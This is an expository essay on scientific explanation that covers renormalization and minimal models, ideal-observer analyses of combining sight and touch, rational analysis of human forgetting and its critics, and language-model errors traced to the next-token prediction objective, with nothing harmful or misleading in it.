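The philosopher Robert Batterman argued in 2000 that "universality" is the physicists' term for multiple realizability, and that renormalization explains it by showing which differences between systems do not matter. Batterman and Rice extended this argument to highly simplified models, including Fisher's model of sex ratios, in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). Their main example is a model fluid whose particles hop between points on a hexagonal grid and change direction when they collide. With thousands of particles and some averaging, it reproduces the flow of real fluids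 through a pipe.

The model shares three features with real fluids: particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve particles and momentum, and no direction is special. Batterman and Rice argue that an explanation must not only list these features but also show why they are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different fluids share them.

In 2015, Marc Lange raised three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. First, if the grid model explains water because both belong to the same class, then water should explain the model equally well, which is absurd. Second, belonging to the class looks like just another shared feature. Third, an explanation can succeed without explaining its own premises. McKenna replies in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is a pattern across many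 fluids. Neither the model nor water therefore has to explain the other. Belonging to the class may be a shared feature, but it is informative only because of the calculation behind it. Without that calculation, the likeness between the model and water could be a coincidence, and nobody would know how far to trust it.

McKenna answers the first objection well. The third is harder to dismiss, and Povich (2016) develops a version of it in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. We can explain this without saying why colour makes no difference to rolling, or why apples and bowling balls are both round. Povich adds that renormalization shows only *that* the details are irrelevant, not why.

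That last claim seems too strong. In the example with random numbers, the factor of √2 does explain why skewness disappears, because addition increases skewness less than rescaling reduces it. But Povich is right that renormalization cannot explain why a particular fluid has the shared features. Liquid crystals, for instance, often have rod-shaped molecules that favour one direction, so the ordinary equations of fluid flow do not fit them. We learn this by studying liquid crystals, not from the renormalization calculation.

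Povich thinks a model explains by correctly showing what the outcome depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. Alexander Reutlinger and Juha Saatsi also understand explanation in terms of how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different, and Reutlinger considers renormalization explanations non-causal. Mathematics alone does not make an explanation non-causal, since a calculation about colliding billiard balls still describes causes. By contrast, the explanation of why a father cannot divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children depends on a fact about division. In *Universality Caused*, Sullivan argues that philosophers who call renormalization explanations non-causal have yet to show that they are disconnected from physical causes in the way the strawberry explanation is.

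It is hard to say whether dimension belongs to the problem or to the material. Nobody can change the number of dimensions of space, but physicists can make magnets whose atoms interact almost only within flat layers, and these magnets have critical exponents close to the two-dimensional values. However we classify dimension, anyone predicting the exponent of a new material would check the same properties.

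### Irrelevant to what?

James Woodward's idea of *conditional irrelevance* describes the result more exactly than "the details don't matter". A detail is conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing it would not change the outcome as long as certain other facts stay fixed. The choice of molecule is irrelevant to β as long as the dimension, symmetry and range of interaction stay fixed, but it can matter if they change. For example, replacing some atoms in a magnet could change the symmetry by letting the magnetization turn freely, and β would then rise from about 0.33 to about 0.37.

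According to Woodward, a higher-level explanation is independent of lower-level detail to a degree that depends on what one wants to explain. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide have the same critical exponents, but their critical temperatures are about −240°C and 31°C. A critic could rightly reject a prediction of hydrogen's critical temperature based on carbon dioxide's because their molecules differ, but that difference is no reason to reject the prediction of the exponent β. Farther from the critical point, the molecules also affect the density curve.

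Fluids and magnets are not solving a problem. Carbon dioxide has no goal that an exponent of 0.326 helps it reach, and an exponent of 0.5 would not be a mistake. Marr's computational level does not apply here, yet the exponent depends less on mechanism than any wasp's sex ratio does. So a likeness between very different systems is not, by itself, evidence that they face the same problem. Someone who knew only that a gas and a garnet share an exponent might look for the function it serves in both, but it has no function in either.

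## Vision and the ideal observer

A visual system, unlike a fluid at its critical point, has problems to solve and can solve them well or badly. One of these problems is judging depth. The two eyes see a scene from slightly different places, so an object's image falls at a slightly different position in each. This difference, called *disparity*, depends on the object's distance. The hard part of measuring disparity is picking out a point on a surface in one image and finding the same point in the other, which a visual system has to do before it can compare the two positions.

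### Matching two images

Béla Julesz showed that people can match the two eyes' images without recognising anything in them. He made pairs of images that each look like a meaningless scatter of dots, with a patch of dots shifted slightly sideways in one of them. Someone who views one image with each eye sees the patch float in front of the background or behind it.

Even if every dot must have exactly one partner, four dots in each eye's view can be matched in 4! = 24 ways, and twenty dots in more than two billion billion. Suppose both eyes see dots at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Matching them in order gives every dot a disparity of 0. Matching them in reverse gives disparities of 3, 1, −1 and −3, as if the surface jumped in depth from each dot to the next. The images don't rule out the reverse matching, but it is a poor guess because surfaces in the world are mostly smooth.

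Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, turned the one-partner rule and the preference for smooth changes in disparity into a procedure. Their simulated network has one cell for every possible match, and a cell starts on if both images have a dot at the positions it matches. The network then updates every cell in rounds. A cell's score is the number of active neighbours with the same disparity, minus twice the number of active rivals (cells that would give one of its dots a second partner), plus 1 if the cell was on at the start. If the score clears a threshold of 3, the cell is on in the next round. For example, a cell that was on at the start scores 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 with eight supporting neighbours and two rivals, so it is on in the next round. With four neighbours and three rivals, it scores −1 and is off. When the images were half covered in dots, the active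 cells began in disorder but after 14 rounds formed the hidden shape, a stack of layers like an upside-down wedding cake.

Marr and Poggio did not present the network as a finding about the brain. They soon proposed a different procedure for human vision, which matches edges in blurred versions of the images before using finer detail. Neither is the standard account today. Neurophysiologists have since found that many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to false matches as well as correct ones, and they usually model this stage as a comparison of filtered patches from the two eyes.

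The constraints have held up better than the procedures, though they have exceptions. When a goldfish swims in a bowl, a single point in the image can receive light from both the glass and the fish, so it has two depths. Marr and Poggio therefore applied the one-partner rule to edges and surface markings rather than to the brightness of each point. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* traces the rule to the assumption that surfaces are generally opaque, and argues that any stereo system, natural or artificial, has to balance a constraint's effectiveness against its flexibility. The right balance may differ between species and situations, since an animal that hunts fish through the surface of a pond faces a somewhat different matching problem from one that lives among rocks.

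### The best possible estimate

The senses are noisy, so the same object produces slightly different responses each time. An *ideal observer* is a calculation of the best possible performance on a perceptual task given the available information. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, base this calculation on how probable each sensory response is for each state of the world, how common each state is, and the loss from each mistake. These determine the best decision rule, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss.

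Suppose someone both sees and feels a block, and each sense gives an estimate of its height. The errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of σ_V for sight and σ_H for touch. If the person gives sight a weight of w and touch a weight of 1 − w, the combined estimate has a variance of

w²σ_V² + (1 − w)²σ_H².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that minimises the variance:

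w = σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²).

Each sense's weight is therefore proportional to its *reliability*, which is 1 divided by its variance. Substituting w into the first formula gives a combined variance of σ_V²σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²), which is always smaller than either sense's variance. If the errors follow a bell curve and all heights are equally likely beforehand, no other unbiased way of combining the estimates gives a lower variance.

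With standard deviations of 1 millimetre for sight and 2 for touch, sight should get a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.89 millimetres. If the block looks 56 millimetres high and feels 51, the best estimate is 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 51 = 55 millimetres.

| Weight on sight | Weight on touch | Standard deviation of the combined estimate |
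|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

A plain average of vision and touch is less precise than vision alone, because it gives the noisier sense too much weight. Near the best weight, small errors matter little, just as a fig wasp loses little by laying a few too many sons. Weights of 0.7 and 0.9 both make the estimate only about 3 percent less precise than the optimum. So it is hard to distinguish an ideal observer from a roughly sensible one by measuring precision alone.

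The derivation does not involve neurons. An engineer who combines readings from a robot's camera and its gripper would use the same weights, as long as the readings had the same variances and independent errors.

### Sight and touch in the laboratory

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested this prediction on four people who did not know the purpose of the experiment. They judged the height of a horizontal bar, on average 55 millimetres, which they saw as a three-dimensional pattern of dots in a mirror. Behind the mirror, two force-feedback devices pushed against the thumb and index finger to simulate the feel of the bar. The researchers could make sight less reliable by moving the dots randomly in depth, at four levels of noise.

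The researchers first measured each sense alone. Participants saw or felt two bars for a second each and chose the taller one. The threshold was the difference in height at which people chose correctly 84 percent of the time. For touch it was about 8.5 percent of the bar's height, or 4.7 millimetres. For sight it rose from 4 percent (about 2 millimetres) without noise to 20 percent (about 11 millimetres) with the most noise. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so these figures are enough to predict the weights. Sight should get a weight of about 0.82 without noise and about 0.15 with the most noise.

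The researchers then let people see and feel the bars together, and secretly made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres. Suppose a bar looks 58 millimetres high and feels 52. If it seems as tall as an ordinary bar of 56.8 millimetres, its perceived height is four fifths of the way from the felt height to the seen one, so sight has a weight of 0.8.

The measured weights were close to the predicted ones, and sight had less influence as its noise increased. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial and nobody received feedback, so participants must have adjusted the weights within the one second they perceived each bar. Thresholds with both senses were also close to the predictions, but they are weaker evidence because the predicted gain from combining the senses was small at the lowest and highest noise levels. Without noise, for example, the formula predicts a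 threshold of about 3.6 percent, against 4 percent for sight alone.

The same formula explains why sight dominates touch in some judgements but not others. In earlier experiments, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular, and they perceived almost entirely the shape they saw. Psychologists called this visual capture. In judgements of roughness, however, touch contributes about as much as sight. The formula predicts capture wherever sight is much more reliable than touch, whereas a general preference for sight would not explain the difference between the two tasks. With very noisy dots, Ernst and Banks found nearly the reverse of visual capture, with touch dominating.

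None of their participants noticed the disagreements, which never exceeded 11 percent of the bar's height. When two senses disagree strongly, people tend to discount one of them. That can be reasonable, because a large disagreement suggests that the senses are responding to different objects. In that case, the simple formula no longer describes the problem.

### Where people fall short

Many researchers took results like these to show that human perception is close to optimal. Rahnev and Denison collected evidence against this view from eight kinds of perceptual task. In one experiment on locating objects by sight and sound, people treated sight as more reliable than it was. In another, on judging texture by sight and touch, they gave sight too little weight. In several studies, people did no better with two cues than with one. Researchers who expect optimal behaviour may underreport such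 results.

Averages can also hide individual errors, because a group whose members favour different answers can look unbiased. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed data from 17 people who judged whether a pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in four sessions each. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person favoured one answer by more than chance would explain.

Later experiments found larger failures in more complicated tasks. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) report four experiments in which people chose among several options, as they often must outside the laboratory, and lost most of the information in the sensory response before the decision. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* re-examined a visual search task on which earlier studies had found nearly optimal performance, and estimated that people fell short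 of the optimum by 18.1 percent on average. The best-fitting model still followed the optimal principles but carried them out imperfectly. In *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*, by contrast, people judged whether line segments belonged together, and a simpler rule fitted their judgments better than the optimal one.

A common reply is that an ideal observer is a benchmark, and that deviations from it are informative. *Optimality of Human Contour Integration* used one to find out why people miss contours hidden among scattered edges. Random errors in people's decisions explained only a small part of their shortfall from the ideal. More importantly, the ideal observer knew exactly which kind of contour to look for in each image, and the participants did not. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* measured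 how far people fell short of the ideal when adjusting their decisions to how often each answer was correct. The shortfall grew when the image was faint, to the same extent in autistic and non-autistic participants. A raw score could not have separated this shortfall from differences in eyesight.

Rahnev and Denison accept this use of ideal observers. They object to treating optimality as the finding, partly because someone free to choose the assumptions can make almost any behaviour count as optimal. Critics make the same complaint about theories of memory. In *Perceptual suboptimality*, Summerfield and Li (2019) agree that "are people optimal?" is a poor question, and ask instead why the distortions arise. Some may arise because the brain uses neurons efficiently. For instance, people averaging several items give too little weight to unusual ones, perhaps because neurons adapt to respond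 most sensitively near the average.

In the benchmark reply, the ideal observer is a tool for measuring how far perception departs from the optimum. We cannot use it to predict how another animal or a machine will perceive unless we also have a reason to expect small departures. Practice may be one such reason, since children do not combine cues optimally until they are about ten, and adults sometimes fail to on unfamiliar tasks such as judging a surface's slant with a single finger. But practice is not always enough, because people locate things by sight and sound every day and still misjudge how far to trust each sense.

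### Does the calculation explain anything?

Some philosophers deny that the formula explains the weights, even where it predicts them correctly. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism that produces it. On their view, a formula that merely fits the data describes what happens without explaining it. They hold, in a passage that Ross quotes and disputes, that models explain "to the extent, and only to the extent" that they reveal something of the causal structure.

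The formula for combining sight and touch does not clearly meet this standard, because it contains two variances that the brain need not represent. Ernst and Banks suggested that some neurons might respond to a range of seen heights and others to a range of felt heights, and that the brain might multiply the two patterns of activity. A noisy image would spread out the pattern for seen heights, which would move the peak of the product towards the felt height. The brain would then weight sight and touch correctly without any neuron calculating the weights.

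Kaplan and Craver do not require an explanation to include every detail. Zednik explains in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* that Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver treat many psychological models as *mechanism sketches*, which describe a mechanism correctly but leave gaps for later research to fill. On this view, the computational level is a useful start on a mechanistic explanation.

Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, replies with a case in which filling the gaps seems to miss the point. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond strongly to a vertical bar, but less strongly if a horizontal bar lies across it. In 1992 the neuroscientist David Heeger explained this by *normalization*, in which the activity of a whole group of cells divides each cell's response. If Eᵢ is the input to one cell, its response is

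Eᵢ / (σ² + ΣE),

where σ² is a constant and ΣE is the sum of the inputs to the group. Suppose σ² is 10 and a vertical bar gives one cell an input of 40 and the others nothing. The response is 40/50, or 0.8. If a horizontal bar then gives another cell an input of 50, the first cell's response falls to 40/100, or 0.4, though its own input has not changed.

Researchers have since fitted the same equation to the retina, the auditory cortex, the control of eye movements and the sense of smell in invertebrates. The mechanisms appear to differ. Matteo Carandini and Heeger concluded in 2012 that these systems share "computation, not mechanism". A more detailed model of any one circuit would leave out what that circuit shares with the others.

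Chirimuuta says that the recurrence of normalization has an *efficient-coding* explanation, namely that normalization lets neurons transmit more information with limited resources. Neighbouring parts of a natural image tend to be alike, so the neurons that respond to them carry partly the same information. Simulations published in 2001 showed that normalization reduces this redundancy in early vision and hearing. The explanation also implies that a different form of normalization would work best if natural images had different statistics.

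Chirimuuta compares the circuits that normalize to a universality class, but acknowledges that physicists can derive the irrelevance of molecular detail, whereas neuroscientists have no such derivation for circuits. They rely instead on the claim that the circuits have similar computational needs. That claim is the weaker part of the argument, because researchers have proposed many functions for normalization, including sharpening a neuron's preferences and picking out the strongest signal, and do not think it does the same job everywhere. Circuits could share an equation while solving different problems, just as fluids and magnets share an exponent without sharing a function. The argument is stronger for a single circuit whose inputs researchers can measure, because they can calculate the best code for those inputs and compare it with what the neurons do.

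Mechanists can also accept that circuits are diverse. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* denies that this diversity shows that computational neuroscience has a separate kind of explanation. Each circuit might have its own mechanistic explanation, just as each wasp species has its own way of adjusting its sex ratio. But a collection of these explanations would not explain why selection or learning keeps producing similar results.

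The philosophers Frances Egan and Oron Shagrir disagree about what belongs in a computational explanation. For Egan, its core is the mathematical function that a system computes. If a component that detects edges in an image computed the same function in another creature's ear, we would no longer describe it as detecting edges, but the theory of the component would not change. In her view, facts about the environment explain why computing the function helps a creature to see. Shagrir includes those facts in the computational theory. On his view, as Zednik describes it, a computation is appropriate when its mathematical description matches a relevant property of the environment. The integrating eye-movement network and the stereo network both meet this test.

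Shagrir's version is more useful than Egan's for making predictions about other systems, because it includes the reason to expect a similar computation in them. Bechtel and Shagrir add that the environment determines which computations a mechanism needs to perform, but that the mechanism may fail to perform them.

We need to know the mechanism to predict what happens when someone interferes with it. Carandini and Heeger once proposed that normalization in the visual cortex depends on a particular form of inhibition between neurons. If so, a drug that blocks the inhibitory transmitter GABA should stop a horizontal bar from weakening the response to a vertical one. Heeger's equation did not predict whether it would. When experimenters applied such a drug, the weakening remained.

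## Human forgetting predicted from the environment

The formula for combining sight and touch predicts what people perceive from the reliability of each sense. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, had proposed a general method for such predictions in a 1990 book. *Rational analysis* predicts behaviour by working out what would be optimal given the task, the environment and the costs. It has six steps:

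1. Specify the system's goal.
2. Describe the environment in which the system pursues it.
3. Assume as little as possible about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the best behaviour from the goal, the environment and the costs.
5. Compare it with what people do.
6. If the two disagree, revise the assumptions and start again.

Forgetting looks like an unpromising subject for this method, since most people regard it as a defect.

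### What memory should keep available

A person's memory holds far more than anyone can search at once. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) therefore treats the goal of memory as keeping available whatever the person is most likely to need. Suppose p is the probability that someone needs a particular memory now, G is the gain from retrieving the right one, and C is the effort of examining one. The best search examines memories from highest p to lowest and stops when pG falls below C. If G is 100 units and C is 2, the search ignores any memory with less than a 2 percent chance of being needed. The person has in effect forgotten that memory, even if a trace remains in the brain. The analysis doesn't specify whether the brain checks memories one at a time or all at once.

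To predict forgetting, one then has to know how the chance of needing something depends on its past use. Anderson and Schooler could not record every demand on people's memories, so they used three written records. The first was two years of *New York Times* headlines, where a reader has to remember what each word refers to. The second was a collection of speech to children, and the third was Anderson's own email, where each message required him to remember something about the sender. Using windows of 100 days (or 100 utterances), they measured how well an item's appearances in the window predicted whether it would appear next.

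For headline words, the odds of appearing today, p/(1 − p), were about 0.14 × d^−0.73, where d is the number of days since the word last appeared. Senders of mail followed the same kind of curve with an exponent of 0.83, and words spoken to children with one of 0.77. The fitted formulas give these chances:

| Days since last appearance | Chance that a word is in today's headlines | Chance of a message from a sender today |
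|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

These curves are *power laws*, in which the odds are proportional to a fixed power of the delay. Each doubling of the delay cuts a headline word's odds by about 40 percent, whether the delay grows from one day to two or from thirty to sixty. An exponential curve would instead fall by the same fraction every day.

Human forgetting also follows a power law, at least approximately. In a study published in 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables, relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days, and measured how much work the earlier learning saved him. Anderson and Schooler fitted his savings with 47.56 × T^−0.126 percent, where T is the delay in hours. This formula gives savings of 48 percent after an hour, 32 percent after a day and 21 percent after 31 days. An exponential curve through the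 first two values would give almost no savings after a month.

### Frequency and spacing

The word "Reagan" appeared 52 times in one 100-day stretch of headlines. Words that appeared that often had about a 52 percent chance of appearing the next day. In the other two sources, speech and mail, the chance was also proportional to past frequency, but lower (76 and 90 percent of the past rate, respectively), because new words and new senders kept arriving. People likewise remember better what they have practised more often.

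The effect of spacing is less obvious. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Arthur Glenberg, people who studied an item twice did better on an early test if the two study sessions had been close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions had been far apart. Anderson and Schooler found the same reversal among words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days. A headline word's odds of appearing again fell as the time since its second appearance grew. When that time was ten times longer, the odds fell to about 32 percent of their earlier value if the two appearances had been less than ten days apart, but only to 63 percent if they had been further apart. A plausible reason is that two mentions in one week often belong to a story that soon ends, while mentions a month apart suggest a lasting topic.

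Anderson and Schooler knew of no theory of memory's mechanism that predicted all three effects in the right mathematical form. They found that form in their measurements of the environment, without assuming anything about how memory works.

### How close the match is

Headline odds fall with an exponent of 0.73, but Ebbinghaus's savings fall with an exponent of 0.126. Anderson and Schooler did not expect the exponents to match, because the odds of needing a memory affect behaviour indirectly. Suppose the number of memories with odds near x is proportional to x^−k, so that a few have high odds and many have low odds. A search in order of decreasing odds reaches a memory with odds q only after examining all those with higher odds, whose number is proportional to q^−(k−1). If q falls with delay T as T^−c, the retrieval time therefore grows as T^(c(k−1)). A power law in the environment produces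 a power law in behaviour, but the exponent in behaviour also depends on k, which nobody had measured for human memory.

The prediction is therefore weaker than the one Ernst and Banks tested, which gave the actual weights for sight and touch. It concerns only the shape of the curve, and many unrelated processes produce that shape. For instance, if items fade exponentially but at widely varying rates, their average can closely resemble a power law. The reversal in the spacing effect is better evidence, because far fewer processes would produce it by accident.

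Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, raise three objections to the study. One, which they credit to an earlier critic, is that people write the headlines. Editors may drop a story because readers are forgetting it, in which case memory shapes the environment rather than the reverse. This is a serious problem for all three sources because people also wrote the mail and spoke to the children. Records of something people do not control, such as the weather, would avoid it.

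Their second objection is that models without Bayesian principles can also produce power-law forgetting. This makes the forgetting curve alone poor evidence that memory adapted to its environment, but it does not count against a theory that makes no claim about mechanism.

Forgetting does not always follow a power law. Several studies after 1991 again found power laws, but some patients with amnesia keep old memories better than recent ones, and people retain an advantage for words they learned early in life. An account based on the environment could hardly predict the effects of brain damage. The advantage for early words is a bigger problem for the account because healthy people show it.

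If memory tracks the environment, it should change when the environment does. The psychologist Joe Austerweil has examined how headline statistics changed as the pace of life quickened, and whether the effects of frequency and spacing on memory changed with them. This is a better test than another comparison of two fixed curves because it can distinguish adaptation from coincidence.

### An error that depends on the task

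In a well-known reasoning task by Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 2 and 7. Participants choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The logically correct choice is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with another number breaks the rule. People often choose the 2 and rarely choose the 7.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this choice is sensible if people are trying to find out whether two things go together in the world at large. In a simple version of their calculation, 10 percent of all cards have an A and 20 percent have a 2. If the rule holds, half of the 2s have an A on the back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only a tenth do, so turning over a 2 helps distinguish the two possibilities. A 7 never has an A on the back if the rule holds and has one a tenth of the time otherwise, so it will probably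 show no A either way. If both possibilities start out equally likely, the expected information from turning over each card is 0.61 bits for the A, 0.15 for the 2, 0.05 for the 7 and 0.01 for the K.

The result depends on As and 2s being rare. If half of all cards have an A and 60 percent have a 2, the 7 is worth 0.31 bits and the 2 only 0.09. Critics pointed out that an A is not rare among the four cards on the table. A review of 65 experiments on a related task also found that the model fitted only if the equivalents of As and 2s were fairly common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people interpret the rule as a conjecture in Wason's task and as an assertion in the related one. That may be true, but they needed this extra assumption to explain the data.

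### Fitting the problem to the behaviour

The sixth step of rational analysis, which allows this kind of revision, attracts most of the criticism. Many rational analyses are *Bayesian*: they combine a *prior*, the probability of each possibility before the evidence arrives, with how well each possibility predicts the evidence. Bowers and Davis show how much the prior matters with a medical test that detects 99.5 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. A positive result means a 33 percent chance of cancer if 0.5 percent of patients have it, but a 98 percent chance if a third of them do. A modeller who can choose the prior freely can therefore defend either answer as optimal.

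They argue that researchers have often done something similar. One model explained why objects seem to move more slowly in poor visibility by assuming a prior that favours slow speeds, though its designers acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem to move faster in poor visibility, and defenders of the approach replied that a prior that rose again at high speeds would fit this result too.

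Researchers can just as easily adjust the goals they assume people have. Football goalkeepers stop more penalties if they wait to see where the ball goes, but they usually jump early. One group concluded that jumping is optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse after conceding while standing still. If goalkeepers had stood still, researchers using the same method would have concluded that they were optimal at stopping penalties.

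In a broader critique, *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love compared this style of research with behaviourism, which also set aside what happens inside the head. They complained that researchers rarely base their assumptions about the environment on measurements. Researchers also seldom compare several Bayesian models of the same task, so a good fit does not show that the chosen assumptions are right. In a commentary, *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011), Uhlmann called this part of a wider tendency to declare judgments rational after seeing the data.

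The forgetting study is less open to this objection than most. Anderson and Schooler already knew what human forgetting looked like, but they could not change what the *Times* had printed. They could choose the sources, the time window, and how to relate the need for a memory to performance in recalling it.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the critics misunderstand the aim of Bayesian modelling. On their account, optimality helps explain why people behave as they do, and behaviour can be optimal only relative to a stated problem. Each model is therefore a hypothesis about which problem people are solving, and experiments can refute it. Experiments cannot refute the general approach in this way, but they cannot refute other broad frameworks either, such as the theory that cognition emerges from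 networks of simple units. Those frameworks also have many adjustable assumptions, and the assumptions of a Bayesian model are at least explicit.

They also point to work that measured its priors. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict, for example, the life span of a man who was now 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. They used a Bayesian model to calculate the best predictions from actual life spans, and people's answers were often close. Another group then matched the answers equally well with a rule that used only two remembered examples, but a later experiment favoured the Bayesian model.

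In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) say their point was that supporters advertise Bayesian models as having fewer adjustable parts than other models, not that Bayesian models have more. They also doubt that a good fit supports a particular set of assumptions, since another set might fit equally well.

Griffiths and colleagues are right that adjustable assumptions are a problem for every kind of model. But they also hope that analyses of this kind will yield laws that hold for any intelligent organism anywhere, and a model that fits is not enough to establish such laws. A prior inferred from human choices may describe only humans, whereas a prior measured in the environment gives some reason to expect similar behaviour from another system in the same environment.

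### Adding the limits of computation

Suppose 70 percent of the cards in a deck are marked A and the rest are marked B, and people guess each card before seeing it. They would be right 70 percent of the time if they always guessed A. Most people guess A on about 70 percent of trials, which makes them right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. People still did this in an experiment that ruled out useful patterns, although one explanation had been that they were looking for patterns in the sequence.

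Griffiths and colleagues describe another explanation, in which people decide by drawing samples from the probabilities in their heads. Someone who imagines one card and guesses accordingly will guess A 70 percent of the time. More samples improve the guess, but each takes time and effort. *Resource-rational analysis* adds such costs to the problem and looks for the procedure with the highest expected benefit after subtracting them. If people follow the majority of their samples, and each sample costs the equivalent of either 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy, the results are:

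| Samples per guess | Accuracy | Net of cost, 1 point per sample | Net of cost, 2 points per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 58.4 | 55.4 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 58.0 | 51.0 |

When each sample takes more effort, a person does best to draw only one, even though the resulting guesses look irrational. Bowers and Davis prefer a simpler explanation, that people repeat a guess until it fails and then switch. This produces the same proportions without anyone having to weigh the effort of sampling.

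Resource-rational analysis depends partly on implementation. In the table, the environment and the goal stay the same, but the best number of samples changes with the resources each sample uses, which depend on the hardware. A computer that could draw a million samples using almost no resources should guess A every time. The calculation also assumes that the system decides by sampling, which is a claim about the algorithmic level. A system that stored the two percentages and picked the larger would not need samples.

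Anderson's original analysis already included a cost, C, but it played a smaller part. Changing C changes when the search stops but not the order in which memories are examined. If C were zero, a system would have no reason to ignore any memory, so the analysis does not predict that every system in the same environment will forget. It does predict which memories should become unavailable first if C is above zero, and this prediction is the same for neurons and chips.

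Assumptions about effort can also bring back the problem of fitting an explanation after the fact. A small group of more intelligent participants did guess A every time, which would make sense if sampling took them less effort. But unless researchers measure that effort separately from the guesses, they can explain almost any pattern by assuming a suitable amount of it. A safer prediction is that a larger reward for a correct guess should lead people to draw more samples and choose A more often. If people decide by sampling and each sample takes some effort, this should hold whatever the exact amount.

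## Language-model errors predicted from the training task

Anderson had to use headlines and mail to infer the problem that human memory solves, but a language model's developers write down its main problem themselves. They show the model text, mostly from the Internet, and the model gives a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the actual token's surprisal, so a probability of 1/2 brings a penalty of 1 bit and 1/1,000 brings about 10 bits. This stage, called *pretraining*, produces a *base model*, which writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Later training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions.

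### Marr's levels in a language model

Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the computational level. Researchers then have to explain a model's departures from the ideal solution at the lower levels, as in ideal-observer analysis. For example, the probabilities of an event and of its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates systematically deviate from that total, much as people's do. At the algorithmic level, researchers can partly infer a model's procedures from its patterns of error. The model's artificial neurons and their connections belong to the implementational level.

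The border between the algorithmic and implementation levels is unclear. Ku and colleagues list circuits, groups of connected artificial neurons, under implementation. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, treat circuit analysis as algorithmic research because it can uncover the steps of a procedure. For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers traced one step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin.

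The task of predicting the next word does not specify those two steps. Keller and Eisenmann add that a simple objective can produce complicated processing, and that people have failed to predict many abilities of language models from the objective, the data and the architecture. Two groups of researchers have tried a narrower prediction, of where language models will make errors.

### Why improbable answers should be harder

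McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from Bayes' rule. (Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction.) The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how common the output is in general. It should not matter in a deterministic task, because only one output fits the input and the first factor is zero for all the others. But a trained network rarely assigns any output a probability of exactly zero, so some wrong outputs remain possible, and the more common ones have an advantage.

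The rot-13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a coded sentence about people building a bridge ends with the words "of their owl". A model that is slightly unreliable at the cipher might give "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as common in that position, the odds are 0.01 × 1,000 to 0.9, or about 11 to 1, in favour of the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues replaced a likely word with an unlikely one in each of their test sentences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the likely word more often than the correct one.

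McCoy and colleagues explicitly place the argument at Marr's computational level, and it does not require a model to carry out this calculation. They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same difficulty. They based that prediction instead on the tendency of neural networks to do better with more training examples.

### The cipher experiments

The main experiment used 100 sentences from a news service. The researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones to make less probable versions, then shuffled the word order of those to make very improbable versions. They encoded all three sets in rot-13 and asked the models to decode them. Other experiments varied the answer or the task in similar ways. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in 2023.

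| Task | Common answer or task | Rare answer or task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (shuffled words) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (ordinary sentence) | 53% (shuffled words) |
| Count letters | 97% (answer is 30) | 17% (answer is 29) |
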